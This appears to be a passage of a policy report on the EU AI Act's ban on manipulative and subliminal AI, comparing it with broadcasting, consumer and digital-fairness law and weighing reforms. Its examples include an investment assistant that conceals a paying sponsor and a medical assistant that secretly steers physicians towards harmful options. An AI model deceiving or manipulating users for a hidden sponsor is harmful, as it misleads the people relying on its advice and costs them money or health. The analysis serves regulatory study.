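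In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the ban on manipulation did not change. The regulation added two bans to the same article, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026.

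National regulators enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. Denmark's agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections of prohibited AI practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The agency is responsible for five of the Act's bans, including the one on manipulation, so the inspections do not by themselves show that anyone has enforced that ban. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published a month later, was about incidents at AI laboratories.

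### A flashed brand, a tuned shop and a sponsored assistant

If a video app used AI to flash a soft drink's logo for 17 ms just before a user ordered lunch, the technique would plainly be subliminal. The Commission mentions rapid image flashes that influence purchases as something the ban may cover. But the flash would probably do little or nothing to change the order, and buying the wrong soft drink isn't a significant harm. The Commission also describes a more serious case, in which a chatbot flashes visual cues to push people into ruinous financial decisions. That would meet the harm condition, but the regulator would still need evidence that the cues could cause such decisions, and the experiments don't provide it.

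Suppose an online furniture shop adjusts colours and pictures for each visitor and keeps whatever sells most. Visitors can see the colours and pictures, and the Commission regards personalised advertising as acceptable in itself. The shop might still be using a manipulative technique if its system learned to make anxious visitors more anxious. The guidelines also treat a seller as manipulative if it secretly infers people's emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. But warm lighting and a pleasant colour scheme are unlikely to impair anyone's decision substantially, and an overpriced sofa rarely causes significant harm. The case against the shop would be stronger if it sold high-interest loans or online gambling.

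The third example is an assistant that recommends investments without revealing that a fund manager pays for its recommendations, although users can read everything it says. If the assistant makes misleading claims, it uses a deceptive technique. If it states only true facts but omits those that favour other funds, the guidelines still support calling it deceptive, because they cite a Court of Justice ruling that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. The assistant also falls outside the Commission's description of lawful persuasion because it conceals its objective.

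Experiments with hidden aims and with chatbots that promote a worse fund give a regulator good reason to expect a substantial effect. The harm depends on how much money is involved. Suppose the sponsored fund grows by 4 percent a year after charges and a similar one grows by 5 percent. Someone who invests €50,000 for 20 years would lose:

€50,000 × (1.05²⁰ − 1.04²⁰) ≈ €23,000

That is a significant loss for most people. If they invested €500 for a year, they would lose €5.

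A medical assistant could cause more serious harm. When an assistant secretly steered physicians towards harmful options, they chose one about half the time. The patients would suffer the harm, but the ban also covers harm to people other than the person the system influences.

| Condition | Flashed brand | Shop that tunes its pictures | Assistant with a hidden sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Yes, subliminal | Only if it exploits a weakness or misleads | Probably deceptive or manipulative |
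| Substantially impaired decision | Unlikely on present evidence | Usually not | Likely |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Rarely | Likely for life savings or medical treatment |

So Article 5(1)(a) targets effective persuasion better than its opening words suggest. It would probably allow the technique that looks like the clearest example of what it bans, and it could prohibit an assistant whose words are all visible. But it probably still leaves out a fund manager who only pays to be recommended, because it covers the company that supplies the assistant and the company that uses it.

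### Bans on subliminal broadcasting

The flashed logo would probably breach a much older rule, the EU's 1989 ban on subliminal techniques in television advertising. The ban is now in Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, and it also covers on-demand services and advertising that video-sharing platforms sell. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Commission's guidelines use flashed images to illustrate the link between this rule and the AI Act. The directive doesn't require proof that the technique works or harms anyone.

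British rules are broader. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, forbids techniques that influence people's minds without their being "aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred". The British code for broadcast advertising has a similar rule that mentions very brief images. Taken literally, this wording could cover a beer advertisement set on a sunny beach, since few viewers know how much the beach affects their liking for the beer. A regulator would probably not apply it that broadly.

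In 1974, after complaints about a television advertisement for a board game that flashed the words "Get it", the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced that subliminal broadcasts were against the public interest because, "whether effective or not", they were meant to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, has said that most experts think subliminal messages don't work, but that using ones that could affect consumers would be deceptive.

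The FCC's policy had a prominent test in 2000, when a Republican advertisement attacking Al Gore's health plan showed the word "RATS" for about a thirtieth of a second. The word was the last four letters of "bureaucrats", and the advertisement's maker denied intending a hidden message. Viewers who replayed the tape could see the word plainly. The FCC took no action against the stations.

Bans on subliminal messages are easy to obey and fairly easy to check, because a recording shows what appeared. They don't help with a chatbot that has confidential instructions to persuade users, because all of its words are visible.

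### Consumer law and deceptive interfaces

Consumer law is more useful against the sponsored assistant. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they otherwise would not. Failing to make a commercial aim clear can count as misleading. The directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair includes paying for editorial content without saying so, as the investment firm did with its newspaper article on pensions.

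The directive has no threshold of significant harm. A hidden payment could therefore make the assistant's advice unlawful even for a €500 investment, and the fund manager could be liable too. The furniture shop would break the directive if its AI-edited photographs showed armchairs that customers would not receive. If it only chose more flattering colours, a regulator would first have to show that the colours were likely to change an average customer's decision. The directive covers only business practices aimed at consumers, so it doesn't protect voters from political persuasion.

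Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A typical example is a website that makes cancelling a subscription much harder than signing up. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the rule applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. A standalone AI assistant would not normally count as a platform, nor would a shop that sells only its own furniture.

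On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to close part of this gap with the Digital Fairness Act. The Act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A blacklist would name designs that are always unfair. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported ten of them shortly before the proposal was published. The Commission could add designs to the list without a new law, and could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect many countries.

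Article 10 would be easier than the AI Act to use against the furniture shop, because it doesn't require significant harm. But a regulator would still have to decide whether a flattering colour scheme manipulates customers or materially distorts what they buy. The proposed rules on personalised advertising are narrower. They would ban advertising based on profiles of people the trader knows to be minors, and profiling that uses sensitive data such as health or religion. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the article on advertising omits a wider ban that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured, on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities.

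Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas but leave open whether it would protect people well enough from AI agents and personalised prices. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after the act comes into force.

Long before the Commission published the act, Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies argued that existing law already addresses these harms, as the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* reports. They have a point about the sponsored assistant, because secret advertising is already illegal. The harder problem is discovering the payment. Their objection is weaker for manipulative interfaces, since the present rule covers only platforms.

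### Does it matter whether the technique works?

The best argument for banning subliminal messages even if they barely work is in the FCC's phrase "whether effective or not". Someone who shows people a hidden message is trying to influence them without giving them a chance to object. That is wrong even if it fails, just as trying to pick a stranger's pocket is wrong even if the pocket is empty.

A ban can also be a sensible precaution. Experiments have tested only a few kinds of flashed message on modest numbers of people, and better technology might make hidden messages work. Legislators are slow, so it is useful to have the rule before the technique works. Advertisers lose almost nothing, because they can show their logos openly.

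These arguments justify the broadcasting bans well, but they fit the AI Act poorly because Article 5(1)(a) requires a likely effect and significant harm. A ban meant to protect autonomy regardless of the size of the effect would require neither. Defenders of the Act could reasonably answer that a fine of 7 percent of turnover is too harsh for a failed attempt to sell a soft drink, and that other laws can deal with lesser wrongs. But then Article 5(1)(a) is mainly a protection against serious harm, and people should judge it by how well it prevents that harm.

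The argument from autonomy is also less convincing for visible techniques. If it were wrong to influence people by any means other than giving them reasons, shops could not play music and charities could not show children on their posters. A simple ban suits flashed messages because they have almost no honest use, but pictures, colours and emotional language have many.

The main problem with emphasising subliminal techniques is that it may distract regulators and companies from other kinds of manipulation. A company might check its videos for hidden frames, find none and conclude that its assistant doesn't manipulate anyone. A regulator with a small staff would learn more by reading the assistant's confidential instructions and asking who pays for its recommendations.

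### A broader meaning of "subliminal"

In 2023, the philosopher Juan Pablo Bermúdez and colleagues proposed a definition of subliminal techniques that doesn't depend on invisible stimuli. They call a technique subliminal if it aims to influence people who are likely to remain unaware of the attempt, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. The Commission's guidelines now use very similar language.

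This definition covers the sponsored assistant, and perhaps the coding agent whose arguments data analysts repeated without mentioning it. It also covers much else, because people are often unaware of how something influences them, such as when a friend's enthusiasm makes a restaurant sound better. The Act's other conditions would exclude the harmless cases, but a definition this broad gives companies little idea of what to avoid.

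A regulator would also need a reliable way to measure unawareness. In the surveillance task, the number of people who counted as having noticed the pairings depended heavily on the test used. Researchers would have to agree on a measure and show that different laboratories get similar results with it. It might be more practical to tell people afterwards exactly what the system had done and let them change their decision. If far more of them changed it than in a group given the same chance without the explanation, that would be good evidence that the influence depended on people not knowing about it.

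### Disclosure of persuasive aims

A law could require disclosure of who funds an assistant and what it is meant to achieve. Consumer law already requires similar disclosure for advertising. The AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, but this doesn't reveal whose interests they serve. A general duty to disclose could also cover political and other non-commercial aims.

Disclosure may not protect people much, though it would be inexpensive and would leave companies no excuse for lying. Revealing a bank's interest in a sale did not weaken its chatbot's influence, and general warnings did not reliably protect people from slanted writing assistants. A more useful notice would name the sponsor and show the best alternative the sponsor would prefer people not to see.

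Before relying on disclosure, legislators would need a trial in which a real assistant randomly gave users no notice, a general warning or a specific notice with an alternative. The trial should measure what people choose, because they may remember a notice and still follow the bad advice. Even if no notice changed people's choices, disclosure would still be worth having because it would tell journalists, competitors and regulators which recommendations to check.

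### Access to companies' experiments

A company that tunes its messages usually knows far more about their effects than any outsider. Detecting a small change in people's choices can take tens of thousands of people for each version of a message. Few university researchers can run a test that large, but a company with a popular app might run one in an afternoon. A law could require companies to keep records of what they optimised, which versions they tested, who saw them and what happened, and to show these to regulators on request.

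The Digital Services Act offers a partial model, because it lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. Extending this access to assistants and advertising systems would help regulators with the hardest part of Article 5(1)(a), showing that a technique was likely to change people's decisions. The data would be useful even if the technique worked through an association nobody had thought of.

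The rule would have to specify what companies must measure. Otherwise, a company could avoid unfavorable evidence by recording sales and never checking whether customers regretted them. Companies would object that the records contain trade secrets and personal data, so access would need strict limits.

A pilot could test whether the records are useful. Researchers could build several versions of a shopping assistant, secretly slant some of them, and give auditors the logs. If the auditors could not tell which versions were slanted, or wrongly flagged too many others, the law would be requiring the wrong records.

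### Limits on what companies may optimise

The most direct reform would restrict the goal instead of the technique. A law could forbid companies to train an assistant to maximise purchases or changes of opinion, at least when people rely on it for advice about health, money or voting. Regulators would then not have to recognise every manipulative trick, because training would reward such tricks less. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026), a policy brief in favour of an ambitious law, similarly traces manipulative and addictive designs to business models that depend on keeping people engaged.

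It is hard to define which goals companies should be forbidden to optimise for. A company that couldn't optimise for sales might optimise for time spent looking at products, which could have much the same result. Even optimising for user ratings can reward flattery. A ban on all optimisation of advertising would stop small businesses from testing which headline describes their product most clearly.

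Such a limit would also leave a lot of persuasion unrestricted. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, instructing a model to use facts and evidence increased persuasion as much as having a proxy model choose each reply did for open models, and more than it did for commercial ones. A company could therefore give an ordinary assistant a hidden aim and get most of the persuasive effect without optimising anything.

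To justify the rule, researchers would need to show that an assistant's training goal affects how well it serves people. They could train one assistant to maximise sales and another to maximise customer satisfaction three months later, randomly assign customers to them, and compare returns, complaints and wasted money. A large difference would support a limit for that kind of advice. If the results were similar, the rule would burden companies without protecting anyone.
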